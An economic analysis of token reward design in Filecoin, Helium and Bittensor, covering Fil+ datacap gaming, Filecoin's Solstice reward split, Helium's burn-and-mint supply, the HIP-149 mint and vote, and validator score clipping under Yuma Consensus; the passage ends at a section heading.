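Filecoin's storage proofs show that a provider holds particular data, but not whether anybody wants it. In 2020 the network introduced Filecoin Plus (Fil+), which relied on human reviewers to judge that. Clients applied to these reviewers, called notaries and later allocators, for datacap, a credit certifying that their data was legitimate. Storage filled with certified data counted ten times as much as other storage in the lottery for block rewards.

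Reiers stresses that the multiplier created no extra tokens, so providers with datacap gained at the expense of those without it. When few sectors had datacap, each of them earned nearly ten times the average. By early 2026, about 83% of sectors had it, and each of these earned only 17% more than the average. A sector without datacap earned 88% less than the average, so the bonus for useful storage had become almost a requirement for staying in business.

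### What approval was worth

A provider whose junk data passed review earned ten times as much as one with empty disks. It also had to pledge ten times as much FIL, so the yearly return on the pledge was about 23% either way, but it needed no more disks or electricity.

Reiers puts the pledge for a 32 GiB sector with datacap at about 1.69 FIL, which is 54 FIL per tebibyte. Suppose a provider borrows the pledge at 10% interest, FIL trades at $1.50, and disks and electricity cost $8 a year per tebibyte:

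| One tebibyte for a year | Empty sectors | Junk data with datacap |
|---|---|---|
| Block rewards | 1.24 FIL | 12.4 FIL |
| Interest on the pledge | 0.54 FIL | 5.4 FIL |
| Remainder at $1.50 | $1.05 | $10.50 |
| Disks and electricity | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Profit | −$6.95 | $2.50 |

Approval is worth $9.45 a year per tebibyte here, regardless of what the disks cost. A provider could afford to pay someone to pose as a client instead of charging a real one. Real data earns the same reward as junk, but the provider also has to receive the files, keep them downloadable and support the customer. Storing junk is therefore more profitable unless the customer's fee covers that extra work.

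Filecoin's *Solstice* (2026), the official introduction to the scheme that replaced Fil+, acknowledges that the old system created opportunities for gaming. Reiers cites community analyses estimating that much of the certified data may not be retrievable. In the same discussion, a participant from FilOz, a team that develops Filecoin's software, wrote that many certified sectors provided little real service. A provider might hold a genuine archive and not bother to serve it, so failed downloads don't prove fraud. There is good evidence that the tenfold reward often went to storage nobody used, but weaker evidence about how much of this was deliberate deception.

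Reviewers tried to tighten the rules. Filecoin Foundation's *Fil+ December 2025 Monthly Update* told allocators to test whether public datasets could be downloaded, stop clients hoarding datacap, and make sure clients were paying. The preferred evidence was a payment recorded on Filecoin, but failing that, allocators could accept a payment on another blockchain or examine contracts and invoices. However, a provider can pay itself from an account it presents as a client's.

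A defender of Fil+ replied to Reiers that clients now got their data onto the network in six or seven days on average. Audits of allocators took about six days, and some automated allocators required only proof that applicants were human. These points address the complaint that datacap was slow to get, but they do little to show that the data was useful.

### Ten times for everyone

Reiers proposed lowering the multiplier from ten to one over 12 months. Another participant suggested giving every new sector the tenfold weight instead, which would equalise rewards sooner because most sectors already had it. Both plans would eventually divide rewards the same way, but under the pledge formula, with February's figures, a weight of one for every sector would lock about 28% less FIL as collateral in consensus pledges than a weight of ten.

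Filecoin's redesign, called Solstice or FIP-0118 (Filecoin Improvement Proposal 118), took effect on 19 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Filecoin Model Estimates 75% Drop in Daily Vesting-Related FIL Inflows* (2026). New sectors now get the tenfold weight automatically, whatever they contain. Older sectors keep their previous weight unless their owners upgrade them, so certification matters only for storage that predates the change.

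Once every sector has the same multiplier, the multiplier cancels out and the block reward no longer favours client data over empty disks. A provider's only direct reward for serving a client is then what the client pays.

Ending certification also took some power over the ledger away from reviewers. A provider's weight determines how often it adds blocks, so datacap affected security as well as income. Reiers calculates that an attacker with datacap could have controlled 51% of the network's weighted capacity using 0.944 EiB of disks. With equal weights, the attacker would need 17.6% more disk space. In 2021, *Explicit Filecoin Plus verified deal premium* discussed separating the subsidy from power over the ledger, but CryptoEconLab recommended postponing this because the economic benefits were unclear.

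### How Solstice divides the reward

In June 2025, Irene and Luca (2025) proposed linking part of the block reward to payments on the ledger. Filecoin (2026) then made paid storage the main aim of its strategy for the year. The notice for a community forum in May, *Filecoin Incentive Reform*, listed how to divide service rewards and guard against abuse as open questions. There was no formal proposal at that point, but the community accepted one in September, and it was running by late October.

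The software now splits newly issued FIL between miners and services, and burns the rest. Miners' share falls from 95% to 50% over roughly nine quarters, on a fixed schedule. The service share goes to Service Orchestrators, registered organisations that bring in paying customers. This share starts at 5% and reaches 10% during the first quarter. After that, it rises by five percentage points each time customers' payments meet a quarterly target. Users' tips still go entirely to the miner who adds the block.

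The payments must go through Filecoin Pay, a system of automatic payments between accounts. FilOz's *Filecoin Pay* gives the example of a payment of $100 a month for three months, which needs no further action once it is set up.

Chan gives the first target as $3,500 in a quarter and makes each later one 2.7 times the last. The table applies those targets to issuance of 21.7 million FIL a year, or about 5.4 million a quarter:

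| Payments needed in a quarter | Service share afterwards | FIL price above which the subsidy exceeds payments | FIL price at which one quarter of the extra share equals the whole target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,500 | 15% | $0.004 | $0.013 |
| $9,450 | 20% | $0.009 | $0.035 |
| $25,515 | 25% | $0.019 | $0.094 |
| $68,891 | 30% | $0.042 | $0.25 |
| $186,004 | 35% | $0.098 | $0.69 |
| $502,212 | 40% | $0.23 | $1.85 |
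| $1,355,972 | 45% | $0.56 | $5.00 |
| $3,661,124 | 50% | $1.35 | $13.50 |

These are the targets as accepted in September. In the first quarter, the network only phases in the 10% share, so by early December it had probably not yet checked payments against any of these targets.

### Who decides

Two programs on the ledger hold the settings, and different groups control them. The first sets the split between miners, services and the burn. A discretionary change to that split requires a published improvement proposal, approval from two Safes (shared accounts that need several people's signatures) and a seven-day wait. An increase triggered by a payment target needs no approval, and nobody can cancel it.

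The second program divides the service share among Orchestrators in proportion to the payments credited to them. It holds the register of Orchestrators and the list of customer accounts that count for each one. Another pair of Safes controls these records and the list of accepted currencies. Their signers can change the register after a waiting period, without a published proposal.

In *Draft Proposal*, a discussion about rewarding companies that bring data to Filecoin, one participant called favouritism and fraud the weak point of Fil+ and argued that rewards should depend only on activity that no person has to verify. Solstice only partly meets this demand. Software can add up the payments, but people still choose who may receive the service share and whose payments count. They now judge organisations and accounts instead of datasets, which is less work but still leaves room for favouritism.

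### How much demand the targets measure

A payment is better evidence of demand for storage than a reviewer's approval, because the payer spends money. The amounts are tiny, though. According to Chan, Filecoin Pay's annualised payments grew from $663 in January 2026 to $59,327 at the end of August, and the number of active payers grew from 73 to 119. A service share of 5% is a subsidy of about 1.1 million FIL a year, which is worth more than August's annualised payments at any FIL price above 5.5 cents. At a share of 10%, the threshold is 2.7 cents.

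August's pace comes to about $14,800 a quarter, enough to meet the first two targets. The service share could therefore double from 10% to 20% without further growth.

Fil One, a cloud storage service that runs on Filecoin, charges $4.99 a month per terabyte. At that price, customers would meet the first target by storing 234 terabytes for a quarter, an amount that fits on a dozen 20-terabyte disks. Meeting the last target would take about 245,000 terabytes, roughly a tenth of the network's capacity in February. Meeting the early targets is therefore very weak evidence of demand for storage, but meeting the last would be substantial evidence if the customers were genuine.

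### When paying oneself is profitable

If only one Orchestrator is registered, it receives the whole service share no matter how much its customers pay. Higher payments benefit it only if they meet a target. Each target met adds 5% of issuance, or about 271,000 FIL a quarter, and the increase remains even if payments later fall.

The last column of the table assumes that the Orchestrator pays for storage nobody needs and never gets the money back. It shows when one quarter's extra reward would cover the whole expense. At $1.50 per FIL, the extra reward is worth about $407,000 a quarter. Each of the first five targets would pay for itself within one quarter, and the last would take nine quarters.

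Paying itself costs the Orchestrator much less if it also owns the provider that receives the payments, or has a private agreement with that provider, because the money comes back minus fees and the cost of running disks. If 5% is lost on the way, the last target costs about $183,000 and pays for itself within a quarter at 67 cents per FIL. The Orchestrator also wouldn't need $3.7 million in cash, because about $282,000 could circulate 13 times in a quarter if the money returned every week.

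Instead of inventing customers, the Orchestrator could refund real ones most of what they pay, much as an Ethereum miner could refund users if miners kept the base fee. People would then upload data they would never have paid to store. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing, because the service share exists to pay for attracting customers.

With many competing Orchestrators, the incentive would be stronger because each would earn in proportion to its payments. Let *Z* be the service share's dollar value per quarter, *V* total payments and *f* the fraction lost when someone pays themselves. An extra dollar of payments earns about *Z*/*V* and costs *f*, so small Orchestrators would keep adding fake payments until

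*V* = *Z*/*f*.

This is the free-entry condition again. At 50 cents per FIL, a 10% service share is worth about $271,000 a quarter. If *f* is 5%, payments would grow to $5.4 million, more than the highest target. Meeting the targets would gradually raise the share to 50%, making *Z* five times as large and supporting $27 million of payments. The network could then report large sales that mostly reflected how little it cost people to send money to themselves.

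### What the safeguards prevent

Registering only one Orchestrator at launch prevents this contest. An outsider who pays themselves earns nothing from the service share unless the Orchestrator agrees to pass some on. The Orchestrator is also publicly known and could lose future rewards if exposed. This protection is temporary, since the signers can admit more Orchestrators and Filecoin aims to let anyone register eventually.

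The register of customer accounts lets the signers reject suspicious accounts. But one organisation can control many accounts, so the signers would need information from outside the ledger to know who is paying.

Anyone can use public settlement records to recalculate an Orchestrator's total and easily spot crude fraud, such as two accounts that send each other the same $10,000 every week. The records can't show refunds made by bank transfer or whether a customer and a provider have the same owner. If someone uncovers false payments after they have triggered an increase, the community has to go through the full process of changing the shares to undo it.

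The rising targets make large increases more expensive to fake, and capping the service share limits the total loss. Holders of FIL have a reason to look for fraud, because every false increase gives an Orchestrator tokens that the software would otherwise have burned. Miners have less reason to care, since their share stays the same.

### What providers give up

Supporters argue that Solstice will bring storage providers more customers. Specialists can sell storage and connect clients' systems to the network while providers run the disks. Providers also avoid datacap applications and compliance checks. The service share can support newer kinds of storage because it isn't tied to one type of proof. If customers don't come, the burn at least slows the growth of the FIL supply. That matters more now because the scheduled release of tokens to Protocol Labs and the Filecoin Foundation ended on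 15 October, leaving block rewards as the main source of new FIL.

Chan compares three paths for payments over 12 quarters, assuming that the network issues about 60 million FIL in that time:

| Growth in payments | Miners | Orchestrators | Burned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little to meet any target | 39 million | 6 million | 15 million |
| 30% a quarter | 39 million | 11 million | 10 million |
| About 170% a quarter | 39 million | 19 million | 2 million |

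Miners receive the same amount in every case. Demand therefore affects how Solstice divides tokens between Orchestrators and the burn, but miners' rewards are cut on a fixed schedule regardless of demand. Miners lose about 35% of their block rewards over the three years even if Orchestrators find no customers.

The cut comes at a bad time for providers. In the discussion of Reiers's proposal, one participant complained that rising hardware prices had left existing providers running at a loss and given newcomers almost no reason to join. EconoTimes also notes that providers focused on block rewards may receive less under Solstice. New sales would have to become very large to replace the lost rewards. At a 50% share, providers give up about 10.9 million FIL a year. Even if the last target were met every quarter and providers kept every dollar, payments would replace that income only if FIL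 were priced below $1.35.

Providers also benefit from the burn because they hold FIL as collateral, but the gain is far too small to make up for their lower rewards. If payments never meet a target, the software eventually burns about 8.7 million FIL a year, a little under 1% of the circulating supply. The reduction in the miners' share would cut a 23% yearly return on the pledge to 11.5%, before any providers leave.

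## Helium: a fixed price for data, rewards for coverage, and a changed supply rule

Helium, a wireless network, sets a dollar price for data, whereas Filecoin lets clients and providers negotiate the price of storage. Helium pays its miners, called deployers, in its own token, HNT, for carrying the data. Deployers own hotspots, radio devices that connect nearby phones or sensors to the internet. Helium launched in 2019 as a network for sensors such as air-quality monitors and later added Wi-Fi hotspots for phones, which now bring in almost all its revenue. When a customer of AT&T or T-Mobile comes near a Helium hotspot, the phone can switch to it automatically and the carrier pays for the data, as Blockworks' *Helium eyes a potential path to deflationary tokenomics* explains. Nova Labs, the company behind Helium, deals with the carriers, and HNT holders vote on changes to the rules.

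### Burn and mint

Users pay in data credits, which always cost $0.00001 each. The only way to create credits is to burn HNT, and the software uses an outside price feed to set how many credits each token yields. If a gigabyte costs 50,000 credits, the user pays $0.50 whatever the price of HNT, burning half a token when HNT is at $1 and two tokens when it is at 25 cents. Deployers receive newly issued HNT on a separate schedule. Issuance fell from 15 million tokens a year to 7.5 million in August 2025 and halves every two years.

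Let users spend *Y* dollars a day and let the network issue *E* tokens a day. At a token price of *K*, users burn *Y*/*K* tokens. Burning equals issuance when

*K* = *Y*/*E*.

The supply shrinks when HNT trades below this break-even price, because the network burns more tokens than it issues, and grows when HNT trades above it. According to Blockworks Advisory's *Q2 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026), users spent $3.35 million that quarter and the network issued 2.02 million HNT, so the break-even price was $1.66. The average market price was about 74 cents. The network burned 4.40 million tokens, more than twice as many as it issued, and the supply fell by 1.3%.

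The market price moves towards the break-even price if people always want to hold the same total dollar value of HNT, because a shrinking supply then makes each token worth more. But with 182 million tokens worth 25 cents each and users spending $9,500 a day, closing half the gap between the two prices would take about nine years. Changes in how much HNT people want to hold will usually affect the price far more.

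### Re-issuing burned tokens

If issuance kept halving, deployers would eventually receive almost nothing. Helium therefore re-issues some of the tokens it burns, up to a fixed limit, a policy it calls net emissions. The engineer Uroš Kalabić argues that this policy eventually destroys the token's value. The argument, from Kalabić's *The Helium network will be worth nothing*, treats HNT as an investment. Let *V* now be the total dollar value of all tokens and *ρ* the yearly return that holders require. Then

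*ρV* = (growth in *V*) + *Y* − *KE*,

with *Y* and *E* measured per year. Burning benefits holders by *Y*, and issuing new tokens to deployers costs them *KE* through dilution. If the network re-issues every token it burns, *E* equals *Y*/*K* and the last two terms cancel. Holders then earn a return only if *V* keeps growing, even when revenue doesn't. If *V* is constant, the equation holds only when *V* is zero.

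Suppose there are 10 million tokens at $1 each and users spend $1 million a year. The network burns a million tokens and issues a million to deployers. Someone who owned 1% of all tokens at the start of the year still owns 1% at the end and has received no income. Kalabić argues that tokens can keep a market price because users need them to make credits, but that nobody has a reason to hold them for long.

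The logic is sound for an investor who cares only about income, but people also hold bitcoin, which pays none. Holders who lock up and delegate their HNT would also keep a small income, because they receive 6% of issuance. Helium is also far from re-issuing everything it burns. Kalabić's simulations limit re-issuance to 50,000 HNT a month, or about 1,640 a day. This matches the second quarter's figures, when the network issued 22,200 tokens a day, compared with about 20,500 on the schedule alone. It burned about 48,000 a day, so it re-issued only 3% of them. At revenue of $9,500 a day, the burn would be small enough to re-issue in full only if HNT rose above $5.80.

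In the simulations, the collapse comes after 18 years if revenue is constant at $1 billion a year, and after 37 years if revenue starts at $2.4 million and grows towards $1 billion. The simulations start with 6 million tokens instead of about 182 million, so these dates aren't forecasts for Helium. Kalabić proposes issuing tokens worth at least half of revenue. Once the old issuance schedule has run down, holders benefit from the other half. With revenue of $1 million a year, that half is $500,000, so at a required return of 10% all the tokens together would be worth $5 million.

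### Paying for coverage before there were customers

Sensor companies had no reason to use a network without coverage, so Helium paid hotspot owners for providing coverage whether or not anyone used it. Under this scheme, called proof of coverage, a hotspot broadcasts a short radio signal, and nearby hotspots that receive it report it as witnesses. Both the broadcaster and the witnesses earn rewards. A venture investor defended the approach in Blockworks' *‘Where Is the Revenue?’ Helium Investors Inquire*, arguing that Helium had to build its infrastructure before it could expect revenue.

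The rewards led people to install hotspots quickly. Schwartz (2022), in *Embattled Helium is attempting a second act as a crypto-powered mobile network*, reports that consumers spent about $500 million on them and that installations peaked at more than 90,000 in November 2021. But over 30 days in the autumn of 2022, sensor data brought in only about $1,150. One deployer, Max Gold, earned about $16,000 in a month from a well-placed hotspot in early 2021. By September 2022 it was earning about $10 a month, as more hotspots shared the rewards and the token price fell.

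This fall in earnings is expected under free entry, but free entry doesn't ensure that new hotspots go where customers need them. A second hotspot on the same street adds little coverage, but it can still broadcast and act as a witness. Helium scaled down rewards in crowded areas, which discouraged redundant hotspots but gave their owners a reason to report false locations.

In June 2026, seven years after launch, most sensor hotspots carried no paid data. *What is HIP149* (2026), a guide by the community website HeliumGeek, counted 163,607 hotspots that earned rewards on 24 June. Of these, 114,267 earned them only for coverage. Among the 49,340 that carried paid data, the top 1% received 43% of the data rewards. The sensor network brought in $23,100 in the second quarter, or about a sixth of a cent per hotspot per day. Some idle hotspots may be useful as reserve coverage, but there was little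 sign that customers needed so many.

### Hotspots that lie about where they are

A deployer can put ten hotspots in one room, register them at ten addresses and use them to confirm one another's locations. These are real devices, unlike the free accounts in an ordinary Sybil attack, but together they provide the coverage of one. The network's list of improvement proposals, copied on uithub, includes several countermeasures. A denylist excludes suspected cheats from rewards. A secure concentrator, a radio component that signs what it receives, makes it harder for an owner to fake reports in software. Neither proves where a device is, and an owner can still move a genuine radio to a different building.

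Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, provides a way to calculate how large a penalty must be. Honest hotspots sometimes fail a check, and dishonest ones sometimes pass. The detection gap is the difference between their chances of failing. A deployer stays honest if

collateral lost + present value of future rewards lost ≥ gain from cheating / detection gap.

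Suppose a false location earns an extra $10 a week. If honest hotspots fail 5% of weekly checks and false ones fail 30%, the gap is 25 percentage points and the penalty for a failure must be at least $40. If friendly witnesses cut the false hotspots' failure rate to 6%, the gap is one point and the penalty must be at least $1,000. If they cut it to 5%, no penalty works, because honest deployers would pay it just as often. Qazi proves this last case for checks that produce only a pass or a fail.

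Colluding witnesses are hard to defeat because several devices can together imitate one device at a false position, a basic result that Qazi takes from a 2009 paper by Nishanth Chandran and three other cryptographers. A verifier can put an upper limit on a device's distance by timing its reply, since radio signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. Several verifiers in different places can then work out the position of a single device. But a cheat with several devices can put one near each verifier and have each reply when a single device at the claimed position would.

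Choosing witnesses at random helps if there are enough honest hotspots nearby. If half of the hotspots claiming to be in an area are honest and the software chooses three witnesses at random, the chance that all three are dishonest is about 12.5%. If only a tenth are honest, the chance is about 73%, and if none are, it is 100%. Cheating is therefore easiest to hide in areas with few or no honest hotspots, where genuine new coverage also adds the most.

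Qazi's framework assumes that the reports reaching the protocol are truthful, so it models collusion only as a smaller detection gap. It also relies on the threat of losing future rewards, which works only if those rewards exceed what the deployer could earn elsewhere. In one of Qazi's illustrations, the network pays honest providers an average of 23.5 units per period, although 13.5 would be enough to keep them. On a network with free entry and a fixed total reward, newcomers would join until this extra income disappeared, and a deployer whose hotspot earns $10 a month has little future income to lose.

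### A price cut that may not have changed anyone's bill

On 4 and 5 June 2026, Nova Labs cut the protocol's rate for carriers' data from $0.50 a gigabyte to about $0.10. A credit still costs $0.00001, but a gigabyte now takes about 10,000 credits instead of 50,000. HNT holders had given Nova Labs control of this rate in 2025 by approving Helium Improvement Proposal 143 (HIP-143). Revenue fell from about $47,000 a day in April and May to about $9,500 a day in the last week of June, while the volume of data held steady.

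Blockworks Advisory presents the steady volume as evidence of strong demand. In a signed commentary in its report, Helium's new chief executive, Mario Di Dio, stresses that carriers didn't pause, renegotiate or reduce their traffic when the protocol's price moved. But the price fell, and customers rarely buy less when something gets cheaper. If carriers had received an 80% discount and used no more data, their demand would be unusually insensitive to price.

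A better explanation is that the carriers' own prices hardly changed. According to the first-quarter report by Blockworks (2026), carriers' contracts typically set prices below $0.50, and the difference is an implicit subsidy from the network. Di Dio, in *The Next Era of the Helium Network*, describes the June change as resetting the rate to what carriers were already paying. The steady volume is therefore almost no evidence about how carriers respond to price. The 20% growth in their traffic over the quarter is better evidence that they find Helium useful at their contract prices.

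The subsidy also inflated earlier reported revenue. In the first quarter, reported revenue from carriers was 145% of the market value of the tokens issued. If carriers were already paying ten cents a gigabyte, their 8,281 terabytes brought in about $830,000, or 34% of that value. Blockworks warned that the ratio would be lower at contract prices but didn't recalculate it.

Blockworks Advisory reports a coverage ratio of 2.2 for the second quarter, falling to about 1.7 at late-June rates. The ratio is revenue divided by the market value of the tokens issued, *Y*/(*KE*), which equals the break-even price divided by the market price. With revenue of $9,500 a day and 22,200 tokens issued a day, the break-even price is 43 cents, so a ratio of 1.7 implies a market price of about 25 cents.

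That price is plausible. HeliumGeek reports that phone-network deployers were earning 3.99 cents a gigabyte on 24 June, or about $3,800 a day for about 95,000 gigabytes. If they received 70% of all newly issued HNT, each token was worth about 24 cents.

The arithmetic is therefore correct, but the ratio is a poor measure of the network's health because it improves when the token's price falls. At the quarter's average price of 74 cents, late June's revenue would have covered only 58% of issuance.

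### Two dominant buyers

Two carriers supplied almost all of the second quarter's traffic, split 53% to 47%, and neither is a price taker. If the larger one left, revenue would fall to about $4,500 a day and the break-even price would fall to 20 cents. Both sides know this when they negotiate, and the carriers can fall back on their own towers. The outcome affects nearly 12,000 deployers, who take no part in the negotiations.

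The risk of depending on one buyer became real in August, when a route carrying T-Mobile's traffic through an intermediary was about to close. Nova Labs estimated that daily users would fall by about 30%, according to HeliumGeek. If T-Mobile was the smaller of the two main carriers, the loss of data could have been closer to 47%. In *Industrial Shifts Aren't Linear*, Di Dio called the arrangement a pilot and attributed the decision to the industry's long-standing distrust of Wi-Fi. Helium's contracts in Mexico and trials in Brazil may eventually reduce its dependence on any one buyer.

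### HIP-149

On 4 June, as the new data rate took effect, Nova Labs published HIP-149. It combined four changes, which holders had to accept or reject together.

The first ended proof-of-coverage rewards on both networks. Phone-network deployers now share rewards according to how much data they carry, which removes most of the gain from claiming a false location. A deployer could still create useless traffic by using an unlimited phone plan to download junk through their own hotspot. The carrier would pay for that data, so carriers have a reason to look for such traffic.

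The second set a floor and a cap on what deployers earn from data. The floor was five cents a gigabyte, half the rate carriers pay, and the cap is 30 cents, three times the carrier rate. Holders who lock up their tokens receive anything above the cap. If regular issuance pays deployers less than the floor, the software mints extra HNT, but no more than the network has recently burned. HeliumGeek therefore calls the floor a target, which deployers may miss for a week or two after the token price falls sharply.

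The floor is a closed-loop rule that shifts the risk of a falling token price from deployers to holders. Suppose deployers carry 95,000 gigabytes a day and regular issuance gives them 14,350 HNT. The floor entitles them to $4,750. At 25 cents a token, they are about $1,160 short and need 4,650 extra tokens. If the price halves, they need 23,650 extra tokens, about five times as many. Selling those tokens could push the price down further.

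The floor took effect on 29 July and was needed immediately. Solana Compass, citing a later proposal, reports that the software minted extra tokens every day, averaging about four fifths of scheduled issuance. The software had to mint 1.6 tokens for each extra token that reached deployers, because the other 0.6 went elsewhere in the network.

The floor resembles Kalabić's remedy, since both guarantee miners about half of revenue. But 1.6 tokens are minted for each one delivered, so paying deployers half of revenue entirely from extra minting would re-issue 80% of the tokens burned. In the earlier example, holders would keep $200,000 of the $1 million a year instead of $500,000.

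The third and largest change was a new mint of about 141 million HNT over 36 months. It issues about 196,000 tokens a day for the first year, and the daily amount then falls to zero over the next two. The tokens go to a fund that Nova Labs manages, to pay for international expansion, engineering and operating costs. The maximum supply rises from about 206 million to 347 million. The old halving schedule continues, as Helium says, and the new tokens are issued in addition to it.

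| | Revenue a day | HNT issued a day | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| April and May 2026 | $47,000 | 22,200 | $2.12 |
| Late June | $9,500 | 22,200 | $0.43 |
| With the floor's average extra minting | $9,500 | 38,600 | $0.25 |
| With the first year of the new mint as well | $9,500 | 234,600 | $0.04 |

The last two rows hold revenue at its late-June level. Revenue would have to grow about sixfold to bring the break-even price back to 25 cents during the first year of the new mint.

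The fourth change created a seven-member advisory council to oversee the new mint. Voters elect five members and Nova Labs appoints two. The council can demand information and call a vote to reduce or stop the mint, but it can't block individual payments or change the data rate.

### The arguments and the vote

HNT fell by 53% in the week after the announcement, according to SolanaFloor's *$HNT Nosedives 53% as Community Pushes Back on Helium Governance Proposal*. Dilution alone could explain much of this. If the tokens' total value stayed the same while their number rose from 182 million to 323 million, each token would lose 44% of its value. But the new tokens arrive over three years and are supposed to pay for growth. In the same few days, Nova Labs also changed its chief executive, sold its consumer phone service and cut recorded revenue by 80%, so the fall can't be attributed to the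 mint alone.

Critics objected to the dilution and accused Helium of inflating its revenue. Noah Prince, a former Helium engineer, compared the change to Uber ending its $3 shared rides once the service had found a market. Helium argued that carriers had adopted the network more slowly than its designers expected, and that the existing schedule funded rewards but not expansion. The claim that expansion needs money is reasonable, but it is less clear that new tokens are the right way to raise it, because at 25 cents the first year's tokens would be worth about $18 million, roughly five times a year's revenue at the new rate.

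The proposal passed in a vote that ran from 25 June to 2 July. Voting power depends on how much HNT people lock up and for how long, and approval required two thirds of the votes cast. Stopping the mint later takes only a simple majority in a vote that the council calls, and Solana Compass (2026) concludes that authorising the mint was harder than stopping it.

That may not be true if Nova Labs votes. drinkyouroj found in *I Had the Wrong Number*, an independent newsletter, that Nova Labs cast 26% of the votes on HIP-143, the proposal that gave it control of the data rate. A co-author of that proposal cast another 24%, partly on behalf of others. HeliumGeek (2026) reports that Nova Labs planned to vote on HIP-149 but said it couldn't pass the proposal alone. If Nova Labs again had 26%, the proposal needed support from about 55% of the other votes. Stopping the mint against Nova Labs' opposition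 would take about 68% of the other votes.

The elected council members also have a financial interest in the mint. Each receives about 352,500 HNT from it over three years, worth around $88,000 at 25 cents a token, and the council ends if the mint ends. In August the council unanimously recommended that the mint go ahead. It had access to confidential information that might justify the recommendation, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

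### Changes within two months

Holders soon amended the new rules. According to Helium's *HIP-150* (2026), the floor rose from 50% to 80% of the carriers' rate on 31 August, for one year with an optional second. Nova Labs gave its 24% share of the phone network's rewards to deployers, raising their share from 70% to 94%. Blockworks Advisory had reported that HIP-149 would already raise deployers' share to 84%, but Helium and HeliumGeek put it at 70% before the amendment. The software also began minting extra tokens directly for deployers, so it no longer had to mint 1.6 tokens for each one they received.

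HIP-150 also lets Nova Labs assign multipliers of up to five to busy sites such as airports. With a multiplier of five, the carrier pays $0.50 a gigabyte and the deployer's floor is $0.40. Helium says the scheme funds itself because carriers pay the extra, which is true as long as they agree to the higher price. Whether they agree is a better test of demand than the June cut.

The outlook got worse for owners of sensor hotspots. The council recommended finding another company to run the sensor network or shutting it down. Nova Labs agreed and aimed to complete a transfer by the end of 2026.

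### Investing under rules that can change

A deployer pays for a hotspot before earning anything from it, and a sensor hotspot has little use outside the network. Once enough people have bought hotspots, the designer can cut rewards, and most hotspots will keep running because electricity costs little. Buyers who foresee this will ask for more in advance. Economists call this a commitment problem. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in 1977 that a policymaker who chooses the best policy at each moment can get worse results than one bound by a rule.

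Suppose a hotspot costs $480 and lasts 24 months. Ignoring electricity and interest, its owner needs $20 a month to break even. If there is an even chance that a vote will end the rewards after 12 months, the hotspot earns for 18 months on average, and the owner needs about $26.70 a month. The network has to pay a third more to attract the same owners, even if the vote never happens.

Helium's deployers had good reason to expect changes. According to HeliumGeek, coverage rewards ended on 6 July, only 32 days after Nova Labs published the proposal. Based on figures for 24 June, 70% of the sensor hotspots then earning rewards would have received nothing under the change. Their owners could vote on it only if they had also locked up HNT, because Helium bases voting power on locked tokens rather than hotspots.

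In August 2025, Nova Labs' consumer phone service began using all its subscribers' payments to buy and burn HNT. These purchases accounted for $2.9 million of the $5.2 million of HNT burned in the fourth quarter, according to Blockworks Advisory's *Helium Token Holder Report Q42025* (2026). The company then stopped the purchases. No rule had required it to continue, so anyone who bought HNT because of the programme was relying on a business decision.

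Making the rules permanent would also have been expensive. Helium would still be paying more than 100,000 hotspots that carry no paid data, and it couldn't have corrected a data rate five times higher than carriers were willing to pay. A designer can keep some flexibility and still reassure investors by announcing changes long in advance, or by continuing to pay existing miners under the old rules for a fixed period. Filecoin's new reward split, for example, lowers miners' share over about nine quarters.

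HIP-149 sets an end date for the new mint in the code, and extending it would require another proposal and more support than stopping it. The old maximum of 206 million HNT had similar protection, but holders voted to raise it by 68%.

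## Bittensor: rewards set by validators who score the miners

Bittensor pays miners for machine-learning work, such as answering prompts or running AI models for customers. A Filecoin provider can easily prove that it holds a file, but no similar proof shows that a translation is accurate or an answer useful. Bittensor therefore also pays validators to test and score the miners. In *Incentivizing Intelligence*, an early description of the idea, Hu, Dawn and Shaabana proposed that AI models rank one another over the internet while a ledger records the scores.

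Bittensor, whose main token is TAO, has up to 128 subnets, each with its own task, miners, validators and owner. Validators score the miners, and each validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it and its supporters have locked up. By default, miners share 41% of the tokens that a subnet pays out, validators and their supporters share another 41%, and the owner gets 18%.

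Just as Helium hotspots could confirm one another's false locations, a Bittensor validator can give high scores to a miner it owns. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* sets out the rule that is supposed to make this unprofitable.

### Combining the scores

Suppose three validators each divide a total score of 1 between two miners, A and B. Validator 3 secretly owns miner B and gives it the full 1.

| Validator | Stake | Scores for A and B | After clipping | Share of validators' reward |
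|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 45.9% |
| 2 | 35% | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 44.6% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0.3 | 9.6% |

For each miner, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half the stake gave or exceeded. Validators 1 and 2 both gave A at least 0.7, so A's ceiling is 0.7. B's ceiling is 0.3 because only validator 3 scored it higher. The software then clips any score above a miner's ceiling to that ceiling.

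A miner's total is the sum of its clipped scores, each multiplied by the stake of the validator who gave it. A's total is 40 × 0.7 + 35 × 0.7 = 52.5, and B's is 40 × 0.2 + 35 × 0.3 + 25 × 0.3 = 26. A therefore gets 66.9% of the miners' reward and B gets 33.1%. Without clipping, B would have received 43.5%.

Validators earn by building up "bonds" with the miners they score. Once scores are steady, and with the default settings, a validator's reward is proportional to its stake multiplied by the sum of its clipped scores. The three validators' sums are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.3, so validator 3 earns far less per token than the others. Including its miner's income, it collects 21.3% of what miners and validators receive. It would have collected 26.6% if it had given the same scores as validator 2, so cheating reduces its income in this example.

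However, the rule rewards agreement rather than accuracy. Even if validator 1 was right that A deserved 0.8, it earns 10% less per token than validator 2.

The protection also fails against a majority. If validator 3 had 55% of the stake and the other two had 25% and 20%, the ceilings would be 0 for miner A and 1 for miner B. Miner B would receive the miners' whole reward, and validator 3 would receive 83% of the validators' reward.

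A coalition with a large minority of the stake may gain a majority over time, because participants can add their rewards to their stake. Bittensor's developers simulated networks of 512 participants in which honest validators disagreed about quality to varying degrees. When disagreement was at the high end of what the developers usually observe, a coalition with 40% of the stake could gradually gain a majority if its miners did at least 30% of the useful work.

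### Why copying pays

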